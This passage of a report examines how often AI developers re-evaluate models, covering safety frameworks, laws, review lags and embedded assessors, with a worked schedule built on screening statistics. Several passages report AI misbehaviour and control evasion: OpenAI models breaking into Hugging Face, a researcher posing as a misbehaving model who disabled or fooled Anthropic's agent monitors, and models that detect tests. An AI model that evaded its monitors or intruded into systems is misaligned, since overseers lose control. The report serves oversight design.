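OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set numeric intervals at first and later dropped them. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute during training. The April 2025 version instead lists situations that need an assessment, such as a new frontier model or a change that makes an earlier assessment no longer apply, like releasing the weights. It sets no interval for re-evaluating an unchanged model.

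In May 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of further training. In 2025 it replaced this schedule with an alert threshold, meant to be low enough that a model which passes today will not reach a dangerous level before the next test. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the threshold. Doctors use the same reasoning for aneurysms, but without a published growth rate or an accepted level of risk, nobody outside the company can work out the interval.

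In 2024, the South Korean company Naver promised to evaluate its frontier models every three months, or sooner if their ability grew sixfold. Amazon's February 2025 framework instead schedules a new evaluation before any major update that could meaningfully increase a deployed model's abilities.

Compute multiples were probably dropped partly because developers now improve models in many ways that the multiples measure badly, such as letting them reason for longer. But it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague rule. If it promises to test "regularly" and then waits nine months, an outsider can't show that it broke its promise.

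### What the laws can enforce

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It sets no interval for evaluations, but the Code does for companies that sign it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Companies that refuse must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

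Article 72 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its life. This is closer to continuous monitoring than to repeated testing, and the article sets no interval either.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them for breaking it. If a developer chooses to promise a test every six months in its framework, skipping one becomes a violation. This gives cautious developers a reason to leave the interval out. Anthropic handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in documents separate from its scaling policy, so the policy's three-to-six-month interval is not necessarily enforceable in California.

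The laws are stricter about incidents. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The EU Code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. All these periods start when the developer learns of the incident or has reason to believe one has happened, so they don't shorten the time it takes to detect one. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to find out that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and a 72-hour limit would have started only after those nine days.

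Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers who do not take part from deploying advanced systems.

### One full reporting cycle

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), which describes the company's models as of 15 July, shows how long a complete cycle can take. METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and on the risk that AI will automate AI research and make progress dangerously fast.

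| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the coverage date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Coverage date | 0 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report | 30 |
| 20 October | METR publishes its review of the misalignment section | 97 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the automated-research section | 113 |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, the public learned of it almost four months later. An early warning is meant to leave time to prepare, and much of that time may have passed before outsiders could read an independent opinion.

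At the recent pace, the best models' time horizon would have roughly doubled during those 113 days, so METR's assessment of the July models was weak evidence about the models in use in November.

Suppose a new risk is equally likely to arise on any day, Anthropic reports every six months, and each review takes as long as this one. On average, 91 days would pass between the risk arising and the next coverage date, and another 113 until the review, for a total of 204. Reporting every three months would save about 46 days. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. If they received it on publication day and met that target, the wait after the coverage date would fall from 113 days to 60. That would save 53 days, slightly more than reporting twice as often.

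These figures measure how long the public waits for an independent review. Anthropic's own staff may know of a risk much sooner, and the rules on analyses between reports should reveal some risks earlier. METR also examined far more than the report, including private data, so some of the delay allowed for a better review.

However, more access does not seem to explain all the delay. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, but it still appeared 67 days after the report was published. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

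Even with good access, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Under version 3.4, one way to cross the automated-research threshold is for AI progress to reach double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and for further acceleration to be likely. Anthropic had revised this definition only a week before the coverage date. METR's central estimate for October is close to the threshold, but the range on either side is wide. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that the threshold "has already been crossed". Her judgement is about the autumn, so it doesn't prove that the July models had crossed it.

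The answer also affects whether an outside review is compulsory. Anthropic must obtain one only if it concludes that a model has crossed this threshold and the public report leaves out important information. A company that wrongly concludes that its model is below the threshold therefore also avoids a compulsory review that could have corrected the error. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can request a review in any case. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Trust had not done so for the August report. METR's reviews went beyond what the policy required.

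The previous cycle shows why a late review can still be useful. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim in February that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) published this review on 8 May, along with an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. For more than two months, readers had only a version that METR found inadequate.

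A regular report can also miss a fault that exists when it is published. Anthropic's February report came out while the company's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed this gap only later and then revised its earlier risk assessment for the worse. The same blog post notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy for its models. Running such tests more often would add little, because the models would keep getting nearly full marks.

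### Assessors who work inside the company

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that outside assessors would work inside the company. The usual alternative is to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Apollo, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, was seeking such a role itself, but the timing of the breach supports its point about pre-release tests.

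METR had already tried working this way. Its June progress report (METR, 2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. A real model would have found this much harder, because the monitors would have caught the researcher's notes and brainstorming almost immediately if they had been able to read them. Testing the model alone could not have revealed either fact. METR now considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of one model at its release.

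Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company wants outsiders to know nearly as much about its systems as it does, including facts it can't publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models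 are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

Unlike the regulator that bank examiners work for, METR cannot order a company to change course, and Anthropic invited it in voluntarily. The arrangement lets outsiders learn more, but Anthropic still makes the decisions.

The access does seem to reduce the reporting lag. On the day METR published its review of the July models, it also published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. That evidence was only a few weeks old. But Anthropic redacted material to avoid helping other developers, so METR could freely share only its broadest conclusions about risk.

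OpenAI's programme is smaller. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The arrangements cover matters such as scope, conflicts of interest, disputes and waiting periods before publication. Waiting periods protect sensitive information but add to the lag.

Two of the assessors have described their assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and at whether monitors could detect the relevant reasoning. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes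 a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

Critics point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access for outside assessors in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge. He thinks it may still satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

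A six-week or four-month assignment is a single long examination. It can find problems that an external test would miss, but it provides no surveillance after it ends. A model that OpenAI starts training the following month would need a new agreement.

### Whether anyone has explained the interval

Anthropic gave the clearest published reason for an interval when it explained why it moved from three months to six in 2024. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late because its staff used the time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities. Some of the tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step before it answers. The company concluded that testing every three months forced its teams to put frequency ahead of thorough tests and better methods.

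The square-root rule shows when this would be a good reason. Suppose a rushed test finds half of all problems, and a thorough one finds them all but costs twice as much. The best interval for the thorough test is about 2.4 times as long, and the total yearly cost of testing and undetected harm is 18% lower. Under those assumptions, moving from three months to six was reasonable. If the extra time had not made the tests more sensitive, doubling the interval would have been right only if the cost of a test had quadrupled.

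Anthropic's reason concerns the quality of the tests and the work they take, but includes no estimate of how quickly a danger could grow between tests. That speed has probably changed since 2024. If AI progress is now twice as fast, a six-month gap allows as much change as a year did then. Anthropic would have to return to a three-month gap, the short end of its present range, to keep the same margin below a danger threshold.

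Version 3.4 also gives a reason for the coverage date. Anthropic wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than the documents it issues with each new model and to remain useful for several months, and staff can't write such reports if they have to add last-minute changes. That is a sensible reason for a short gap between the coverage date and publication, but it doesn't explain the interval of three to six months between reports.

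SB 53 sets a three-month interval for summaries of internal risk assessments but lets developers propose a different schedule. The EU Code sets a six-month interval for updated reports. Neither text gives a reason for its interval. Thompson and colleagues published the growth rates of aneurysms and the two risks their focus group would accept, so another doctor could disagree with either and calculate a different interval. An AI developer could allow the same kind of check by publishing how fast it expects a dangerous ability to grow and what chance it accepts that the ability will cross the threshold before the next test.

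## Put together a schedule and check that it works

A hypothetical company runs one model on its own servers for 20 million users. The model can search the web, run code and send email. The company wants its schedule to cover three problems: an update that shifts the model's behaviour, a new way to get around its misuse filters, and a dangerous ability that the model gains when it has better tools.

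### Set the intervals

The company first writes down its assumptions. All the numbers are invented, although eight behaviour shifts a year matches the minimum rate in Anthropic's accounts of faulty changes to Claude.

| | Behaviour shift | Way round the filters | Dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems per year | 8 | 12 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm for each year a problem lasts | $20m | $8m | $100m |
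| Cost of a scheduled test | $20,000 | $250,000 | $1m |
| Sensitivity of that test | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Problems per year that triggered tests stop before release | 4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Problems per year that live monitoring reveals | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Problems per year left for scheduled tests | 2 | 3 | 0.2 |

Most of the harm from a dangerous ability would come in a single attack. The company assumes a 10% chance of an attack costing $1 billion for each year the ability remains available, which gives an expected cost of $100 million a year.

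Scheduled tests only need to find the problems in the last row. The formula for imperfect tests then gives best intervals of about 8, 30 and 94 days, which the company rounds to 1 week, 4 weeks and 12 weeks.

To catch behaviour shifts, the company runs a quick test before each of its roughly 100 updates a year. It also asks the live model a fixed set of questions every week and plots the results on a cumulative-sum chart. Between tests, software checks for a rise in complaints and corrections. OpenAI has a repeatable test of how well its models follow its Model Spec, which sets out how they should behave. It reports scores of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking, though the two-point fall may be noise.

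Every four weeks, specialists spend a week trying to get past the misuse filters. An AI monitor reads all live sessions, and when someone publishes a new technique, the company tries it on the model the same day.

Expert testers get three weeks to check for dangerous abilities, using the best agent software they can find. The company also tests the model with each important new tool before releasing the tool to users, and again when outsiders release much better agent software.

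### Count the whole delay

A problem lasts until someone fixes it, so the company adds up every stage from onset to repair.

| Average days for a problem that a scheduled test finds | Behaviour shift | Way round the filters | Dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the interval | 3.5 | 14 | 42 |
| Extra wait when a test misses the problem | 3 | 28 | 21 |
| Run the test | 1 | 7 | 21 |
| Review the results | 1 | 3 | 10 |
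| Decide what to do | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Fix the problem | 1 | 10 | 45 |
| Total | 10.5 | 63 | 153 |

The extra wait assumes that tests miss problems at random, so blind spots would make the real delay much longer.

When live monitoring reveals a problem, the company fixes a behaviour shift within 4 days and a way round the filters within 12 days. The yearly costs below include these problems.

| Yearly cost | Behaviour shift | Way round the filters | Dangerous ability |
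|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tests | $1.0m | $3.3m | $4.3m |
| Triggered tests | $0.5m | $0.1m | $1.2m |
| Expected harm | $1.6m | $6.5m | $8.4m |
| Total | $3.1m | $9.9m | $13.9m |

Monitoring costs another $2 million, so the whole schedule comes to about $29 million a year.

For the misuse filters, fixing problems faster can be worth more than testing more often. Testing every two weeks would cut the delay by 21 days for each of the three problems a year that scheduled tests find. This would prevent $1.4 million of harm but add $3.3 million in testing costs. Cutting the repair time from ten days to three would save only seven days per problem, but for all 12 problems, including those that monitoring finds. That would prevent $1.8 million of harm a year, so the company should do it if it costs less than that. One way might be to keep an engineer on call who can block a technique quickly.

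### Change the least certain number

The cost of an attack is the company's weakest assumption. The table shows a suitable interval for the dangerous-ability test if the true cost is a tenth of the company's estimate or ten times it.

| Cost of an attack | Interval | Average delay until the fix | Scheduled tests per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 40 weeks | 300 days | $1.3m | $1.6m |
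| $1 billion | 12 weeks | 153 days | $4.3m | $8.4m |
| $10 billion | 4 weeks | 111 days | $13.0m | $60.8m |

A tenfold change in the rate of such problems would have the same effect on the intervals.

If the company tests every 12 weeks and an attack would really cost only $100 million, it wastes about $2 million a year. If an attack would cost $10 billion, the same schedule costs about $14 million a year more than testing every four weeks. The company therefore has more to lose by underestimating the harm than by overestimating it.

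Even the four-week schedule has a worst-case delay of 111 days, 90 of them after the test begins. Halving those 90 days while still testing every 12 weeks would prevent about $25 million of harm a year, more than switching to a four-week interval would. A three-week test every four weeks would also leave the testers almost no time for anything else.

### Count the problems that surface between tests

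Breast-screening programmes judge their schedules partly by counting interval cancers, which appear between screens. Women in Britain aged 50 to 70 are offered a mammogram every three years. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* (Kilburn-Toppin, Rothwell and colleagues, 2026) covers 55,010 women who attended one British screening site. Screening found 463 cancers, and another 260 appeared between screens. Scheduled screening therefore found 64% of all the cancers, a share that Lee and Zelen call schedule sensitivity.

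Shorter intervals usually raise this share. British Columbia changed its advice from yearly to two-yearly mammograms in 1997. *Comparison of 1- and 2-year screening intervals for women undergoing screening mammography* (Wai, D'yachkova and colleagues, 2005) estimated that screening found 76% of cancers on the yearly schedule and 58% on the two-yearly one. It also cites a British randomised trial in which screening found 71% of cancers on a yearly schedule and 50% on a three-yearly one.

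A large gain in schedule sensitivity may still do little for patients. Wai and colleagues estimated that 90.4% of the women with cancer would survive it for ten years if screened every year, compared with 89.2% if screened every two years. The British trial found no significant difference in predicted survival. An AI developer should use schedule sensitivity to check whether its tests find problems first, and separately measure whether finding them earlier reduces harm.

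To calculate the share for AI, a developer has to record whether each problem was found by a scheduled test, a triggered test, live monitoring or an outsider, such as a user, journalist or attacker. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misbehaviour by its models, and comes with six reports. A developer could use records like these for the calculation if each one included how the problem was found and the dates when it began, was found and was fixed.

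No single target suits every programme. *Comparison of Mortality Among Participants of Women’s Health Initiative Trials* gives the range of results from earlier studies: interval cancers made up 12% to 26% of cancers with yearly screening, 17% to 33% with two-yearly and 32% to 38% with three-yearly. A developer can instead work out what share its own schedule should find. Suppose that outsiders expose a hidden problem after an average time W, with the same chance every day. With an interval of T and a sensitivity of s:

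share found by scheduled tests = s(1 − q) / [(T/W) × (1 − (1 − s)q)]

Here q is e^(−T/W), the chance that a problem stays hidden from outsiders for a whole interval. If the filter bypasses that monitoring misses stay hidden for 60 days on average, the shares are as follows.

| Interval | Share that scheduled tests find before outsiders do |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 85% |
| 2 weeks | 74% |
| 4 weeks | 58% |
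| 12 weeks | 31% |

On its four-week schedule, the company should therefore expect monitoring to find about nine of the 12 problems each year, scheduled tests about two and outsiders about one. (The cost estimate ignored outsiders, so it overstates how long these problems last.) If outsiders find three in a year, that may well be bad luck, because chance alone would produce three or more about one year in eight. If they find five or more, which would happen by chance in only about 1% of years, the company should look for a fault in its schedule.

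The first round of testing also finds problems that have built up over time. *What should the detection rates of cancers be in breast screening programmes?* calculates that a woman's first mammograms should reveal about three times as many cancers as normally appear in a year, and that later rounds, held every three years, should reveal about twice as many. If an AI developer finds fewer problems in its second round than in its first, that alone doesn't show that the system has become safer.

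An average delay can hide some very long ones. *Personalized Schedules for Surveillance of Low Risk Prostate Cancer Patients* (2017) compares schedules by the number of biopsies and the delay in finding a more dangerous cancer, and reports how much each varies. The schedule of PRIAS, a large surveillance programme, needed only 0.3 fewer biopsies per patient than a yearly schedule, and its delays varied more. A developer should report its longest delays as well as the average.

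The check should also count missed tests. *Evaluation of optimal strategies for breast cancer screening in Ghana* simulated screening every two years. Mammograms found 38% to 47% of cancers if every woman attended, depending on the test's sensitivity, and 31% to 39% if some did not.

### Find out why a test missed the problem

When a cancer is diagnosed between screens, specialists re-examine the earlier mammogram to see whether the test missed it. In Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues' study, about 13% of the invasive interval cancers they could classify were visible on the earlier mammogram in hindsight. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* cites another re-examination in which the share was about 35%.

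A cancer that nobody can see on the old mammogram may still have been there, because dense breast tissue can hide a tumour. Of the interval cancers with no visible sign on the old mammogram, 72% were in women with dense breasts, compared with 41% of those that specialists could see in hindsight. Doctors can't repeat the old examination with a better scanner, but an AI developer that keeps a copy of each version it tests can run new tests on the old system.

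| What the developer finds when it looks back | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The old results already showed the problem | Reviewers overlooked it | Improve the review |
| The old version has the problem, but the results did not show it | The test missed it | Run more trials or add new questions |
| The old version does not have the problem | It began after the test | Shorten the interval or add a trigger |

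New attack techniques need a different check, because the old version will usually be vulnerable to them too. The developer should search its logs to see whether anyone used the technique before the last test.

Timing is also a clue. Problems that surface mostly near the end of an interval suggest that it is too long, while those that surface soon after a clear result suggest a weak test. In Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues' study, 20% of the interval cancers surfaced in the first year after screening, 30% in the second and 50% in the third.

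*Estimation of screening test (Hemoccult®) sensitivity in colorectal cancer mass screening* turns this second clue into a rough measurement. It divides the number of cancers that appear shortly after a negative test by the number expected without screening. The result is roughly one minus the test's sensitivity. For example, if ten faults a month surface in a company's untested products, but only four surface in a similar set of products during the month after a clear test, the test's sensitivity is about 60%.

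### Plant problems and check at random

Airports use planted problems to measure how well security screeners read X-rays of luggage. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. Real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise get little feedback. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results before judging any screener, and using a large set of images that represents the items screeners have to find.

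An AI developer can keep old versions with known faults, deliberately train others to have faults, and mix them all into its scheduled tests without telling the testers. Users should never have access to these versions. If the invented company's weekly test catches 14 of 20 planted behaviour shifts, the test's sensitivity is probably between 46% and 88%. Although this range is wide, a weekly test is reasonable at either end, because the best interval is about six days at one end and ten at the other. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 70% to 60% would take about 350 planted faults before the fall and 350 after it.

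The company can also use a planted fault to measure how long it takes to respond. If only the head of the testing team knows the fault is artificial, the company can time the review and the decision as well as the test. Such a drill would reveal a delay, such as a two-week wait for a meeting, before it slowed the response to a real problem.

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and Sheahan (2026) points out in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only across the full range of real use. The developer therefore also needs random checks of activity that its monitor did not flag.

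Suppose reviewers read 500 unflagged sessions a week, or 26,000 a year, and find a real problem in 13 of them, or one in 2,000. With a million sessions a day, the monitor would be missing about 500 problems a day, with a plausible range of 270 to 860. If it correctly flags 1,500 a day, its sensitivity is about 75%, probably between 64% and 85%. The company could learn almost nothing from one week's sample, so it should pool the results over the year.

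Random checks can also show whether tests before release predict what happens afterwards. OpenAI says that traditional evaluations tend to favour situations where a problem has already occurred, so they may give a poor estimate of how common the problem is in real use. Its Deployment Simulation method instead uses recent user data to predict how often a new model will misbehave. A developer could compare the predicted rate with the rate reviewers find after release. If the two often differ widely, the developer should rely less on the prediction when setting an interval. Outside evaluators usually can't get this private data, so OpenAI researchers have investigated whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations, could replace it.

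### Compare two intervals fairly

A developer that changes its re-evaluation interval and then compares this year with last year may mistake the effect of some other change for the effect of the new schedule. Wai and colleagues faced this problem because mammography might have improved after 1997. They checked this by looking at women in their forties, whom the programme had invited every year throughout. The cancer detection rate in this group had risen by only 0.1 per 1,000, so better imaging probably did not explain the results. An AI developer can make a similar check by keeping some products on the old schedule.

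Assigning products to schedules at random is better still. One study in *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening* assigned women under 50 to yearly invitations if they were born in an even-numbered year, and to invitations every three years if they were born in an odd-numbered year. For AI, a random draw would be safer than a fixed rule like this, because staff could predict the rule's result and might arrange for a favoured product to get the schedule they wanted.

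Suppose a company with 40 products tests 20 of them every four weeks and 20 every 12 weeks. It expects outsiders to find 30% of problems in the frequently tested products before the company does, and 50% in the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it needs about 90 problems in each group. At four problems per product a year, the trial would take a little over a year, or longer if problems within a product tend to be alike.

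If all the products use the same model, testing one may lead the company to repair them all, which would make the difference between the groups harder to detect. The company could instead test a randomly chosen half of the behaviours every four weeks and the other half every 12. This also works for a developer with only one product.

More frequent tests will tend to find more problems even if both groups have the same number. The company should therefore give both groups the same thorough test at the end and count the problems that remain. Wai and colleagues made a similar comparison. They estimated 716 cancers per 100,000 women over two years with yearly screening and 713 with screening every two years, so the schedule seems to have changed how doctors found cancers but not how many there were.

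A company that has decided to adopt a new schedule can introduce it in steps. It might divide its 40 products into five groups and, in random order, move one group to the new schedule every three months. At each step before the last, some products are still on the old schedule, so the company can separate the effect of the interval from changes that affect every product. Whichever design it uses, it should still test products in both groups after material changes and agree in advance what would end the trial early.

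None of these designs can show directly whether a schedule prevents very rare disasters. If 2% of products have a severe incident each year and the new schedule halves that rate, the company would need about 2,300 product-years in each group to detect the effect. With 20 products in each group, that would take about 115 years.

Breast-cancer researchers have similar difficulties. In *Effectiveness of early detection on breast cancer mortality reduction in Catalonia (Spain)*, Rue, Vilaprinyo and colleagues (2009) say that further trials of early detection are impractical because they are long and expensive, and because participants don't keep to their assigned group. They instead used Lee and Zelen's model, which predicts that mammograms every two years achieve almost 80% of the reduction in deaths that yearly ones do.

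*Prediction of higher mortality reduction for the UK Breast Screening Frequency Trial* fitted a model to the sizes of the tumours in that trial, among other data, to predict how many women would die. An AI developer could similarly measure near misses, or how many days serious faults last, and use the results to estimate the effect on disasters. The estimate would depend on the assumed link between these measures and disasters, which could be wrong. In the FACS trial, more patients had surgery meant to cure them, but survival did not clearly improve.

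### When to tighten, relax or stop

Before it sees the results, the company should decide what would make it change the schedule. Otherwise, a team that finds the tests inconvenient can explain away a year of bad results.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Outsiders find clearly more problems than expected, and most began after the last test | Shorten the interval or add a trigger |
| Outsiders find more problems than expected, but the last test should have caught them | Improve the test before changing the interval |
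| An ability gets close to a danger threshold, or progress speeds up | Shorten the interval |
| Staff often skip or rush tests | Add staff, or run fewer and better tests |
| Planted faults show that the test has become more sensitive | Consider a longer interval |
| Several rounds find nothing, planted faults still get caught, and outsiders find nothing either | Lengthen the interval by one step |
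| The model gets almost full marks every time | Replace the test |
| No result would change what the company does | Stop the test |

*The Impact of Model Assumptions on Personalized Lung Cancer Screening Recommendations* supports the advice about sensitivity. It compares several lung screening models and finds that those with a more sensitive test are more likely to favour long intervals.

A clear year doesn't always justify relaxing the schedule. The invented company expects only one dangerous ability to get past its triggered tests every five years, so about four years in five should be clear. If the true rate were ten times higher, the chance of a clear year would be only about 14%. One clear year is therefore some evidence against the most pessimistic assumption, but it doesn't show that the company's original estimate was too high.

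It can also make sense to stop testing a system that will soon be retired. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Procedure Manual Appendix IX* lists short life expectancy among the factors that can reduce the benefit of screening. If a company will retire its model in four weeks, a test for dangerous abilities that takes three weeks to run and ten days to review will finish after the model is gone. The company should save the money for testing the replacement, unless customers will keep using the old model or its weights will become public.

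The company can also stop testing for a dangerous ability once it accepts that the model has it and applies the strongest safeguards permanently, because another positive result would change nothing. It should then spend the money on testing whether those safeguards still work.
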